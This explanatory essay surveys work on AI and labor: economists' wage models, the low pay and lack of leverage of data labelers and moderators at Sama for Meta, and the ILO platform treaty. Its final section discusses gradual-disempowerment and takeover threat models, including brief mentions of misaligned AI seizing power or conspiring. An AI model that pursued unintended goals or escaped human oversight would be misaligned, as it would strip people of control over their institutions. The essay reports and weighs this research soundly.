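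He then divides work into two kinds. The economy can't keep growing without bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, logistics and science. Supplementary work can stay at its present level while everything else grows, and his examples include the arts, hospitality and academic economics. Restrepo shows that machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, perhaps alongside people, because a fixed supply of human labor would otherwise hold back the whole economy. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves.

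One objection comes from trade theory. Economists have argued since the nineteenth century that two countries both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, because each can concentrate on what it does relatively well. By analogy, AI should always leave some work for people. Restrepo replies that this does not protect essential work. If only people produced energy, for example, AI's output of everything else would grow while energy output stood still, and it would soon be worth using some compute to produce energy too.

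Wages then depend on how much compute it would take to replace the worker. If reproducing an hour of an accountant's work takes compute that could otherwise produce goods worth 30, employers competing for her will pay her 30 for that hour, because employing her frees the compute for other uses. They won't pay more, because they could use the compute instead. The machine's price also capped the worker's pay in the wage bargain above, but there the employer kept part of the gain, whereas in Restrepo's competitive market her pay rises to the cap. Someone doing supplementary work that machines don't do earns less than this cap, since otherwise employers would automate her job too.

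Her wage also stops rising with the economy. Suppose compute produces 70 units of output and people produce 30, so the labor share is 30 percent. If compute grows tenfold, its output also grows tenfold, to 700, because more compute can expand every essential task at once. People still produce 30, so the labor share falls to about 4 percent. Wages haven't fallen, but nearly all the growth has gone to the owners of compute.

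Restrepo illustrates how far this could go with estimates of computing capacity. A human brain performs perhaps 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, and all the world's computers together could one day perform 10^54, far more than all human brains combined. He puts present capacity at 10^21, equivalent to between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains. Eight billion brains perform at least 8 × 10^25 operations a second, so computing capacity would have to grow at least 80,000-fold to match them. Machines may need far less compute than a brain to do a particular job. Still, these estimates show that Restrepo's zero labor share is a long-run limit and may be a long way off.

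He also argues that workers as a group can't be worse off than before AGI, because if they were, some of them could set up a zone without AI, produce as they used to and earn their old wages. This is compatible with the collapse in wages in Korinek and Suh's model, because Restrepo starts from an economy in which human skill is the only scarce resource. Today's workers also use machines, buildings and land, and as Restrepo acknowledges, those who left for a zone without AI would have to compete with the AI economy for them. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages fall to what people would produce with no machines, which is 0.5 units of output with their parameter values, compared with about 1.4 at the start. Neither model therefore guarantees that people will earn what they earn now.

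Individual workers can lose a great deal even where total wages rise. If compute is scarce, machines take over gradually and workers have time to move to other work. If compute is plentiful and each advance in AI takes effect at once, wages can jump up or down. A group of workers whose scarce skill may have earned them a large premium then suffers a sudden loss when machines learn the last task that only they could do.

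### Acemoglu's low estimate

The same kind of model can also produce very small numbers. Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated in 2024, was the best-known low estimate of its time. He relied on Hulten's theorem, by which the productivity gain roughly equals the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average cost saving on each. He assumed that AI would affect about 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years and cut their costs by about 14.4 percent on average. This gives a 0.66 percent gain over the decade in total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labor and capital used. He thought even this might be too high, because the early evidence on savings came from tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

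GDP would rise somewhat more, because firms would also invest. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives his estimate as 1.1 to 1.6 percent over ten years. American GDP has grown by about 3 percent a year on average since 1947, so AI would add about as much in a decade as the economy usually adds in four to six months.

Acemoglu's estimate depends entirely on the two numbers he multiplied. If AI affected 40 percent of tasks and saved 30 percent on each, the same calculation would give 12 percent, although the theorem is less accurate for changes that large. He based his 4.6 percent share of tasks on studies of what the language models of 2023 could do and of how many uses would pay for themselves within ten years. Korinek and Suh asked what would happen if the share eventually reached 100 percent. His forecast and their scenarios are compatible, and someone who now expects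 much more capable AI can keep Acemoglu's method and change his numbers.

Acemoglu's estimate is less reassuring for workers than for people worried about rapid change. A technology that displaces people but barely raises productivity, known as "so-so technology", can lower demand for labor. Acemoglu predicted that AI would widen the gap between income from capital and income from work, and he told MIT that nobody yet knew where the new tasks for people would come from. Since he signed "We Must Act Now", he seems to have become more worried about how powerful AI might get, but he has long criticized what companies are building.

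### Where economists arrive at bargaining power

Restrepo's model has large implications for workers' bargaining power, although none of these models includes bargaining. At present, production needs both people and machines, so a strike by everyone would stop most of it, even though workers receive only a little over half of what the economy produces. In the example with 700 from compute and 30 from people, the same strike would reduce output by about 4 percent, a loss no greater than the workers' own wages. Restrepo comes close to this point when he remarks that if half of us stopped working today the economy would collapse, but that in a world with AGI "we would not be missed". He treats this as a question of meaning and purpose, though, and doesn't discuss strikes.

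In Leduc and Liu's model, workers and firms bargain over pay, so the mere option to automate holds pay down. The effect is strongest in a boom. Workers could normally demand much more then, but automating also becomes more attractive to firms, so pay rises by less than productivity and the labor share falls. A falling labor share can therefore have a cause that the competitive models leave out.

Brynjolfsson, one of the organizers of "We Must Act Now", extended the argument to politics in his 2022 essay *The Turing Trap*. In 1950, the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging a machine's intelligence by whether it could pass for a person in conversation. Brynjolfsson thinks researchers and companies have been too attached to imitating people ever since. When AI helps people do things they could not do before, firms still need the people, who can insist on a share of the value they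 help create. But firms can replace people when AI imitates them. Workers then lose economic and later political bargaining power, and come to depend on whoever controls the technology. They are trapped because they no longer have the power to change this arrangement.

Brynjolfsson also considers imitation the less valuable goal. If an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job of his time, the Greeks would have had more leisure and more pottery, but nothing they couldn't already make. He believes that technologists, executives and policymakers still have too much incentive to automate. In his account, people choose what kind of AI to build and could choose differently, whereas in Korinek and Suh's, automation advances by itself at a fixed rate. The weakness of his view is that the same system can both help workers and replace them. A language model that helps a junior lawyer draft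 contracts may let her firm avoid hiring another, and the developer may have no say in the outcome.

In *AI's Economic Peril*, a 2023 essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, Korinek and Stephanie Bell argue that AI endangers democracy through its economic effects as well as through disinformation. AI may reduce demand for labor and concentrate income among owners of capital and a few AI companies. Greater inequality weakens democracy, and a weaker democracy does less to reduce inequality.

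Bell and Korinek's argument depends on income inequality, while Brynjolfsson's depends mainly on whether anyone needs the worker. If a government paid everyone a generous income out of the profits of AI, incomes would be less unequal, which would remove the first step in Bell and Korinek's argument. On Brynjolfsson's account, people would be better off, but they would depend on the government to keep paying and would have little to withhold if it stopped.

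### What the models hold fixed

The politics in these essays is mostly missing from the formal models, including Korinek's own. His model with Suh has a single household that stands for everyone and owns all the machines and all the labor. When wages collapse, this household loses pay but gains more from its machines, so it ends up richer. A family that lives on wages and owns no machines would become poorer. Restrepo separates the owners of compute from workers, and he mentions a universal income or public ownership of compute as ways to share the gains, but he doesn't model who would bring this about.

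The models also treat property rights and the form of government as fixed. The owners of machines keep what they own and do not use it to change the law. Where a government appears, as in Korinek and Suh's exercise on slowing automation, it wants wages to grow as fast as possible. The model does not explain why it would still want this when wages are a tiny part of national income, and this omission is Kulveit and colleagues' main criticism of the economists.

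Economists have good reasons to leave politics out of models of automation. If laws, ownership and technology all changed at once, it would be impossible to tell which had lowered wages. The finding that wages can collapse even under perfect competition is also stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone abusing power. Economists do study institutions elsewhere. Acemoglu, for example, shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics for research on how political institutions form and affect prosperity. However, the task model he built with Restrepo includes only firms, workers and machines. It can show workers' share of income shrinking, but not whether they could still use their votes to increase it.

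## Ethicists: data workers and the power of employers

Economists see new tasks as the main reason automation has not pushed pay down over the long run. Building AI has created new tasks on a large scale, such as labeling images, rating chatbots' answers and sorting through violent videos, and developers still depend on people to do them. Yet many of these data workers earn very little and can lose the work overnight. Ethicists think their pay mostly reflects the power of the companies that buy the work, whereas in a competitive market it would reflect what the work adds to the product.

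### Cheap and out of sight

The anthropologist Mary L. Gray and the computational social scientist Siddharth Suri named this labor in their 2019 book *Ghost Work*. Software that seems to run by itself often passes difficult cases to people the user never sees. Gray and Suri argue that better automation doesn't end this, because each advance leads companies to try software on harder jobs, where people again have to fill the gaps.

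Williams, Miceli and Gebru, in *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence* (2022), go further and treat cheap labor as one reason modern AI exists. In 2009, researchers released ImageNet, then the largest collection of labeled pictures. They had bought the labels through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone could pay strangers a few cents for a small task, so even a university could afford to have a million pictures labeled. Three years later, a neural network trained on ImageNet beat every rival method by a wide margin, and companies turned to such systems, which needed huge amounts of labeled data. Williams and colleagues conclude that companies would spread harmful systems more slowly if they could not exploit workers, because the systems would cost too much.

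Companies also have reasons to keep the workers out of sight. According to Williams and colleagues, pressure from venture capitalists to use AI has led startups to hire people to impersonate chatbots. They also report that an investment firm found no meaningful use of AI at 40 percent of 2,830 European AI startups, though this is evidence of overselling more than of hidden labor. Talk of machines that think, or that will soon replace everyone, draws attention away from the people doing the work. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna argue in their book *The AI Con* (2025) that such hype also helps employers devalue people's work, whether or not the machines can do it.

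In a 2023 essay for the Social Science Research Council, Williams and Miceli call the harms of AI "a direct result of deliberate human decisions" by companies in pursuit of profit. Acemoglu makes a similar complaint about what AI companies build, whereas in Korinek and Suh's models automation advances at a fixed rate.

The weakest part of the 2022 essay is its claim that machines able to do all human tasks are "far from reality". The essay came out a few weeks before ChatGPT, and AI has improved a great deal since. But its argument about labor does not depend on this claim. Williams and colleagues point out that Amazon's warehouse workers and drivers supply data for systems that may one day replace them, so a company can need people to build a machine and displace them afterwards.

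### How buyers of data work hold down pay

Technology companies often do not employ the people who label their data. SOMO, a Dutch nonprofit that investigates multinationals, counted almost 500 companies that collect or label data for AI (*Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, 2026). It reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 of them. Arends (2026), in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, describes two common types of intermediary. Sama, a San Francisco firm with offices in Nairobi, employed staff who worked shifts for clients such as Meta. Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, treats workers as independent contractors and pays them per task.

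The client sets the budget and can leave, while the intermediary signs the contracts with the workers. Workers can therefore bargain only with a firm that has little to offer. Joan Kinyua, the president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, told Arends that if she worked directly for Meta, it would pay her well and protect her from harm.

Data work also has few large buyers. Kenya's AI outsourcing sector depends heavily on a handful of American clients, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* (2026). Economists use "monopsony" for markets in which employers can hold down pay because workers have few other buyers for their labor. Byambasuren's estimate for German manufacturing measures this power. A similar estimate for data work would show how much of the low pay comes from a shortage of buyers and how much from low pay in the other jobs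 open to workers.

The indirect evidence suggests that even large intermediaries are weak. When Meta gave notice in Nairobi, Sama tried and failed to change Meta's mind. Scale AI lost several longtime customers after Meta bought nearly half of it in 2025, and reportedly laid off 14 percent of its staff about a month after the deal, according to Mint's *Scale AI layoffs*.

Platforms shift further risk to workers by paying per task. Suppose a task pays 10 cents and takes two minutes, so an hour of steady work brings in 3 dollars. If the worker spends 20 minutes of each hour waiting for tasks or reading instructions, she earns 2 dollars. An employer who paid by the hour would pay for those 20 minutes.

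The platform can also close her account, which ends her income without a formal dismissal. Human Rights Watch (2026) has documented that platform workers often have little recourse when this happens. Platforms may close accounts over mistakes that aren't the workers' fault. Williams and colleagues describe platforms that give instructions in English to people who don't speak it and ban those who misunderstand the rules.

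Secrecy protects the client and makes it risky for workers to seek public support. According to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people*, Sama workers told two Swedish newspapers in February 2026 that they had been reviewing footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. The footage included people undressing, having sex and using the toilet. A Sama worker whom Arends calls Grace said that Meta had emptied the work queues by about midnight on the day the story came out. Managers then tried to find out who had talked, warning, "if we find you, we are going to deal with you."

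In April, Meta ended the contract and Sama announced 1,108 layoffs. Meta said that Sama did not meet its standards, while Grace said that managers blamed the newspaper story. Either way, workers who had not spoken to the press also lost their jobs.

Clients can also move work to another contractor or country. In 2023, Meta had moderators at more than 20 sites worldwide, according to TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions*. Sama, which employed moderators in Nairobi, did the bulk of Facebook's moderation for Africa, as Hellerstein (2023) reported in *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*. The moderators' language skills did not stop Meta from giving the work to another outsourcing firm, Majorel. Moderators whom Sama had dismissed allege that a blacklist kept them out of the same jobs there.

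### What data workers report

Most of the recent pay figures come from individual workers or the firms they criticize. Williams and colleagues reported pay as low as $1.46 an hour after tax in 2022. In 2026, after more than ten years at Sama, Grace was earning 30,000 Kenyan shillings (about $230) a month before tax. If she worked eight hours a night, five nights a week, that comes to about $1.33 an hour. Another former Sama worker, whom Diario de León's *La cara oculta de la IA de Meta* calls Kamau, earned 32,154 shillings a month plus a bonus of 2,173.

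Sama has said that it paid four times the local minimum wage, and Meta has said that its contractors must pay above the industry standard in their markets, according to the Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). These statements don't necessarily contradict the workers, because Grace compared her pay with the cost of living in Nairobi, while the companies compared it with what other employers there pay.

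The two sides conflict more directly over working conditions. Moderators described watching videos of murder and child abuse for hours without enough access to counselors, while Sama said it offered unlimited mental health support. Both could be true. Grace said Sama had counselors on site, but she didn't trust them because they spent their lunch breaks with top management. Williams and colleagues reported that software also held Sama's moderators to a 50-second limit for each decision, however long or disturbing the video.

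The Data Workers' Inquiry tries to get beyond what outsiders can learn by hiring data workers as researchers. It adapts an older Marxist practice in which workers investigate their own workplaces. It employs them for two to four months and pays them for all their hours. They choose the questions and methods, interview their colleagues, and present the results as they like, for example in essays, documentaries, comics or podcasts. Some sign their work and others stay anonymous. The project covers nine countries on five continents, and its published inquiries include work by people in Venezuela, Kenya, Syria, Brazil, France and Germany.

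Miceli, who helps run the project, had already interviewed about a hundred data workers herself. She thinks only people who depend on the work can know what that is like, and that they know better what to ask. The method should therefore bring out practices that a questionnaire would miss. It cannot show how common they are, because the project recruits only workers who belong to a union, works council or similar group. These workers may be angrier, but they may also be better protected than people who are afraid to organize, so their accounts could make conditions look either worse or better than they generally are.

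Counts of data workers are no more reliable than the pay figures. Williams and colleagues refer to "millions" of underpaid workers. The World Bank has estimated that 435 million people earn money through labor platforms, but that figure includes taxi drivers and couriers, and it may leave out people like Grace, who had an ordinary job with an outsourcing firm.

### Why being needed is not enough

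Data workers can lack leverage even though companies need their labor, because a company that needs labelers may not need any particular one. The cost of hiring someone else can cap a labeler's pay, just as the price of a machine did in the earlier wage example.

Suppose a labeler's work is worth 40 an hour to an AI company, and she could earn 5 an hour in other work. Equally good labelers in another country cost the company 8 an hour, so it will pay her at most 8. If they split the gain from hiring her equally, she gets 6.5. The company still cannot build its product without labelers, but it keeps most of the value of their work. The table leaves out the intermediary's share.

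| Illustrative case | Least she accepts | Most the company pays | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelers abroad cost 8 | 5 | 8 | 6.5 |
| Labelers in both countries bargain together | 5 | 40 | 22.5 |
| They bargain together, but software can label for 10 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Minimum wage of 12 in her country only | 12 | 8 | no job |
| Minimum wage of 12 in both countries | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Organizing raises data labelers' wages because the company then needs these particular workers, not just any labelers. Laws can raise wages too, but a law in one country may only move the work to another. This is why ethicists insist on organizing across borders. Williams and colleagues want data labelers in Argentina to learn from moderators in Kenya, and well-paid engineers to use their greater security to help contractors. They also praise Turkopticon, a website where Mechanical Turk workers rate the people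 who hire them.

Meta's withdrawal from Nairobi fits the first row. More than a thousand people did work that Meta paid for, but Meta could still stop buying it from them within weeks. In the example, however, replacements are equally good and immediately available. A labeler who knows a rare language or has medical training would be harder to replace, so the cap on her pay would be higher.

This is a problem for Kulveit and colleagues' idea that institutions serve the people they need, which may hold for a population but not for most of the individuals in it. They could still be right that people lose leverage when nobody needs them. But data workers never had much leverage even though they are needed, so other workers' leverage must come partly from something else, such as scarce skills, unions or labor law.

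### Courts and unions in Kenya

Content moderators in Kenya have tried both organizing and suing, and their lawsuits have moved slowly. Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated Facebook content for Sama, sued Sama and Meta in 2022. He says Sama fired him for trying to form a union. In 2023 about 185 other moderators sued over their dismissal, pay and mental health. Meta argued that it had no operations in Kenya and was not their employer.

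In June 2023 a judge of Kenya's labor court called Facebook the moderators' "true employer", according to Foxglove's *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023). Foxglove is a British legal group that campaigns for the moderators, and the worldwide consequences it expected have so far not happened. Settlement talks collapsed in October 2023. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal confirmed that Kenyan courts could hear the cases against Meta, but it refused to make the companies keep paying the moderators in the meantime.

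The labor court has since combined the cases and ordered a Meta director, Laura O'Hanlon, to appear for cross-examination. allAfrica's *Court Backs Facebook Moderators in Case Against Meta, Sama* treated this as a ruling in the moderators' favor, although it was a procedural step. According to Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026), the larger group's case returned to court on October 19, 2026, and the court had not yet ruled on their claims of forced labor, union-busting and psychological harm.

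Sama, one of the defendants, is winding down and selling its assets, as Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, based on a letter to the company's creditors. Sama blames the lawsuits, but losing the Meta contract in April must have hurt as well. If the moderators win, Meta may be the only defendant able to pay a large award, so it now matters more who employed them. Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*, reported that the Oversight Lab, an African human rights group, now wants compensation for data workers and tighter regulation of outsourcing firms.

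Kenya's government has its own reasons to hesitate. It celebrated a $10 million pledge from the outsourcing company ADEC Innovations, tied to 2,000 jobs. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, argues that wanting such jobs has effectively put the government on Meta's side in a separate case about Facebook posts during Ethiopia's civil war. Kenya competes with India and the Philippines for a few clients, so it is in much the same position as the labeler in the table, because those clients can go elsewhere.

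Workers have continued to organize outside the courts. Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that Kenya's Data Labelers Association represents people who train AI, moderate content and write the messages of sex chatbots. Such groups can publicize conditions and help workers compare terms. To bargain for higher pay, they would also need a client that could not take its work elsewhere, and the Nairobi workers did not have one.

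### A treaty on platform work

An international treaty addresses the problem of one country acting alone. On June 12, 2026, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labor, adopted its first treaty on platform work. It covers online work such as data labeling and content moderation, as well as driving and delivery. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. The United States, home to most of the big buyers of data work, voted against it, and the United Kingdom abstained, according to Human Rights Watch.

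The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) requires states to protect platform workers' right to organize and bargain collectively, even if the workers are self-employed. Its other rules relate to most of the methods buyers use to hold down data workers' pay.

| Method | What ratifying states must do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Outsourcing chains | Divide responsibility between platforms and intermediaries | How to divide it |
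| Piece rates | Ensure full and timely payment for all, and the minimum wage for employees | Whether self-employed workers get a minimum wage |
| Account deactivation | Ban deactivation on unlawful grounds, and ensure explanations and reviews of automated decisions | Which grounds are unlawful, apart from discrimination |
| Secrecy | Have platforms explain pay, terms and automated systems, while protecting their commercial secrets | Whether workers may talk to the press |
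| Moving work abroad | Preferably apply the law of the country where people do the work | Whether clients may take their work elsewhere |

De Stefano (2026) argues in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* that the convention's rules matter most in combination, because together they recognize software that allocates, rates and prices work as a form of management. In his reading, the right to withdraw from serious danger also protects online workers from continued exposure to harmful content. De Stefano is a law professor who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, and courts may read the text more narrowly than he does.

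It is doubtful that the treaty would cover Grace. It defines a platform as an entity that uses automated decision-making systems to organize or facilitate work at a client's request. Outlier seems to fit this definition, but Sama was an ordinary employer with offices and shifts. Grace's lawyers could argue that Meta was the platform and Sama its intermediary, because she did all her work on Meta's software. If that argument failed, she would depend on existing Kenyan employment law, which did not prevent the layoffs.

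The treaty binds only states that ratify it. It comes into force a year after the second ratification, so it cannot take effect before June 2027. States may exclude limited categories of workers or platforms. The ILO had planned to adopt detailed guidance alongside the treaty but ran out of time.

### Specialists, automation and workers who value the job

One reply to the ethicists is that AI developers now need fewer people to label pictures of cats and more people to judge code, law or medicine, whom they have to pay well. Developers do seem to want expert labels. Stan (2026) reported in *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* that Meta had drafted elite engineers to label data. Their unit of 6,500 people was in open revolt, and even Meta's chief technology officer called the reorganization "atrocious". But these engineers were already on Meta's payroll, so this doesn't show that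 outside specialists are paid well to label data, or that many generalists have become specialists.

The engineers could also protest in a way that Sama's workers could not. Williams and colleagues note that companies tolerate more dissent from highly paid staff because competitors would quickly hire them. Even so, Amazon disciplined two designers, Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, after they helped organize a climate walkout, and fired them when their group invited office staff to hear from warehouse workers. American labor regulators found the firings illegal, and Amazon settled. Specialization can give a data worker a better outside option, which supports the ethicists' view that pay depends on bargaining position, but it does not help people who keep doing the simpler work.

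Another reply is that automation will solve the problem by ending the work. Developers can use one model to grade another's answers, and filters trained on moderators' decisions take over part of moderation. The layoffs in Nairobi are poor evidence for this, because neither Meta nor the workers blamed automation. Arends quotes a market forecast that sales of data labeling will rise from $1.2 billion in 2024 to $10.2 billion in 2034. This suggests continued demand, although such forecasts are often generous, and sales could grow while the number of workers fell. Even a partial threat of automation could hold pay down. In the table above, software that labels for 10 removes most of what labelers gain by bargaining together. If the software becomes good enough to replace them, the ethicists' complaint about low pay for necessary work becomes the economists' problem of displacement.

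The strongest reply is that some workers want these jobs. Kamau was unemployed for years, then earned about 7,000 shillings a month as a security guard. Sama paid him more than four times as much, and he told Diario de León that the job let him become financially independent and move into his own home. He also thought the reports about intimate footage were exaggerated. He said many of his colleagues moved back in with their parents when the contract ended.

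Kamau's gain was real, but it also gave his employer power over him. A worker whose pay would fall from 32,000 shillings to 7,000 has a strong reason to accept a fast pace, night shifts or a rule of silence. At the start of 2026, contracts at Sama went from a year to one or two months, so workers could feel how easily they might fall back. If Kenya alone raised its standards, people like Kamau could lose these jobs. If every country where clients buy data work did so, clients would have fewer places to go, and the main risk to workers would be that software became cheaper than they were.

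## Alignment researchers: gradual disempowerment

A company that can easily replace any one data worker still has to hire somebody. Alignment researchers ask what would happen if it no longer had to hire anybody, and if governments and armies no longer needed people either. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud gave the best-known answer in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025). They argue that people could permanently lose control of their civilization even if no AI system ever tried to take it.

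### Six claims

Kulveit and colleagues build their argument from six claims:

1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly produce what people want, though nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems in line in two ways: explicitly, through deliberate acts such as voting and buying, and implicitly, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
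4. Where the systems already reward things that harm people, AI will collect those rewards more efficiently and increase the harm.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one makes failures in the others worse.
6. If several of them fail together, people may lose the ability to command resources or affect decisions, and in the end perhaps even to feed themselves.

They call the last outcome an existential catastrophe, because humanity would have lost its future for good, whether or not anyone was still alive.

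Suppose a mayor wants to halve bus drivers' pay. The drivers can vote against her, which is explicit influence. Even without elections, she couldn't cut pay so far that nobody turned up to drive, and this limit is implicit alignment. A strike is also explicit influence because it is deliberate, but it works only because the city needs drivers. If the buses drive themselves, the drivers can still vote, but a strike no longer disrupts service, and the need for drivers no longer limits how little the mayor can offer them.

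The second claim is hard to test, because no society has ever run without human labor. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, defends the thesis in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025) but thinks the first two claims overstate how well existing institutions work. He writes that our systems often do a terrible job and that we get by because there is so much wealth to waste. Even dictators have had to keep their people alive and able to work and fight, but beyond that they could do much as they liked. Implicit alignment therefore better explains why rulers generally keep their populations alive than why some populations live well.

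### The economy

The process begins, as in the economists' models, with firms replacing workers because machines are cheaper. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI can also replace the people who decide what a firm buys, builds and invests in. A firm whose AI decides in seconds can outpace one whose managers need a week of meetings. Managers who insist on making decisions themselves will therefore tend to lose business, and eventually their jobs, to those who don't.

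Falling wages also weaken people as consumers. In the example from Restrepo's model, where compute produces 700 units of output and people produce 30, people who live on wages could together buy only about 4 percent of what the economy makes. Companies would have little reason to find out what they want. Most demand would come from the owners of compute, governments, and other companies buying energy, chips and buildings.

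Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of resources and decisions shrinks, though their standard of living may still rise. In absolute disempowerment, people become worse off than before and may struggle to meet basic needs even as the economy produces more than ever.

For example, suppose that people run half of an economy's firms and leave the other half entirely to AI, with each half producing 50 units a year. Human-run firms grow by 3 percent a year and AI-run firms by 5 percent, because human decisions are slower. After 50 years, human-run firms produce about 219 units and AI-run firms about 573. The human-run share of the economy has fallen from 50 to 28 percent, although human-run output has more than quadrupled. This is relative disempowerment, and many people would gladly accept it.

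Relative disempowerment can become absolute if both halves need the same scarce things. If land prices rise in line with the AI-run half, they go up more than elevenfold, and people whose income has quadrupled can afford less than two-fifths as much land as before. Korinek and Suh's result about resources in fixed supply works in a similar way. A smaller share of the economy also leaves people less able to outbid others and fund political campaigns, which makes it harder for them to stop later losses.

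The example assumes that people get nothing from the AI-run half. If it pays them dividends, their income has not fallen behind. Much of the dispute about the thesis concerns this assumption.

### The state

Governments depend on citizens first for revenue. Suppose the government in Restrepo's example taxed all income at 30 percent. Before compute grew tenfold, it would have collected 30 units, 9 of them from wages. Afterward it would collect 219 units, still with only 9 from wages. A tax revolt by workers would have cost the government 30 percent of its revenue before the growth in compute, but only about 4 percent after it.

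A ruler with machines that could patrol, watch and fight would also no longer have to worry about soldiers refusing orders. The same machines would make it easier to find the organizers of a protest before it started.

Law is the least obvious case. Legislators might ask AI systems which laws to pass, then have them draft those laws, and eventually rely on them to explain "what the law even is". Each step could be sensible, since the AI might give better advice than the officials it replaced. But legislators who no longer understood the law would struggle to tell if the advice had stopped serving voters. In time, governments might treat human judgment as a delay or a security risk.

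Mowshowitz doubts that the link between taxation and political representation matters much, because ordinary people already have little sway. He gives more weight to their ability to refuse, including by rebelling or not being there to do the work. In his version, a government could keep taxing wages yet have nothing to fear from wage earners. Historical evidence on whether economic usefulness brings political power is therefore important to the thesis, and that evidence is mixed.

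### Culture and the links between systems

Culture is the third system. An idea that makes its followers unable to work or raise children tends to die out with them, because a society needs productive people. This check weakens once machines do the work. AI systems would also create more of what people read and watch, and some people would turn to them for companionship. Ideas could then spread because they hold attention or suit the companies that promote them, even if they leave people worse off.

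Kulveit and colleagues think the three systems are more dangerous together than separately. Suppose voters demand a tax on AI companies to protect wages. The companies can spend some of their growing profits on lobbying and on persuading voters that the tax would make the country lose its technological lead. If the tax fails, the companies grow further and have more to spend next time, while workers have less. People would normally use the state to correct the economy, or public opinion to correct the state, but here both of these corrections have already weakened.

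The remedies Kulveit and colleagues propose include limits on what AI may decide or own, human oversight of important decisions, faster and more representative democratic procedures, and AI delegates that argue for people's interests. Mowshowitz objects that oversight means little if the overseer can't understand the decision and will lose her job for slowing it down. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

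In July 2025 they published an eleven-page version at the International Conference on Machine Learning, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. The January title named a type of risk and the new one claims that humanity faces it, but the argument in the abstract is the same. In the lay summary, which is nearly identical to the January paper's, they still admit that there is no plan, so half a year of criticism had not led them to weaken their main claims.

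### No hostile AI required

Gradual disempowerment does not require an AI that seizes power to pursue goals its makers did not intend, which is the subject of most older warnings about AI. Mowshowitz points out that the AIs need not be misaligned (pursuing goals that their developers or users did not intend), disobey, misunderstand their instructions, revolt or conspire with one another. Robert Wiblin's August 2025 interview with Duvenaud presents the thesis as holding "even if every AI does exactly what it's told".

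Others had made similar arguments. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), Paul Christiano described misaligned AI causing humanity to go "out with a whimper", and *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* treats Kulveit and colleagues' work as extending his prediction. Andrew Critch imagined automated companies trading with one another until they used up resources that people need to live. Atoosa Kasirzadeh expects many smaller harms from AI, such as surveillance, manipulation and economic instability, to make society less resilient until it collapses.

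### The Intelligence Curse

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine give deliberate choices a larger role. They argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because they can affect whether the powerful stay in power, by voting or by threatening revolt. Silicon Valley firms provided free meals and laundry because they could not easily find other engineers, and states build schools partly because educated citizens earn more and pay more tax.

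AGI would remove the first reason. Drago and Laine compare it to oil, because it takes a lot of capital to produce, a few organizations control it, and the income from it doesn't depend on most of the population. Their title refers to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in natural resources to do worse for their citizens than countries with more varied economies. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would resemble a rentier state. Parents might still want human teachers, but the state would have less reason to pay for schools. If it taxed AI companies to give everyone an income, it might fall behind states that didn't.

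Drago and Laine and Kulveit and colleagues agree that institutions serve people largely because they need them. They differ most over who ends up with the power:

| | *The Intelligence Curse* | *Gradual Disempowerment* |
|---|---|---|
| Why most people lose influence | The powerful stop investing in people who bring no return | Institutions stop depending on people and drift away from what they want |
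| Who has power at the end | Those who control AI, land, energy and the state, at least for a while | Possibly no person at all |
| Effect of making AI obedient | Helps its owners, and so may leave everyone else weaker | Not enough, because competition and institutions still push people aside |
| What might prevent it | Strong democratic institutions, or an economy in which human work still counts | No known plan |

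Drago and Laine's version is easier to believe, because it assumes only that powerful people follow their interests, which they often do. But in their account the powerful have two reasons to look after people, the value of their work and the political pressure they can apply, and AGI directly removes only the first. Governments already spend heavily on retired people, who do little paid work but vote. For the curse to take hold in a democracy, votes would also have to lose their influence. Drago and Laine accept much of this and call democracy a likely precondition for escaping the curse. They are more pessimistic about autocracies, where people's main means of pressure is revolt, which AI could help the ruler detect and suppress.

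### Whether obedient AI would keep people in charge

Most critics of *Gradual Disempowerment* agree that AI could take power from most people, but doubt that everyone would lose it. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which he calls rough notes, Tom Davidson argues that humans as a group would still own nearly everything, though people with no capital would be in trouble. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems did earn wages, developers could make more copies whenever the pay exceeded the cost of running one, so wages would fall to about that cost. Governments could also tax AI's earnings at more than half.

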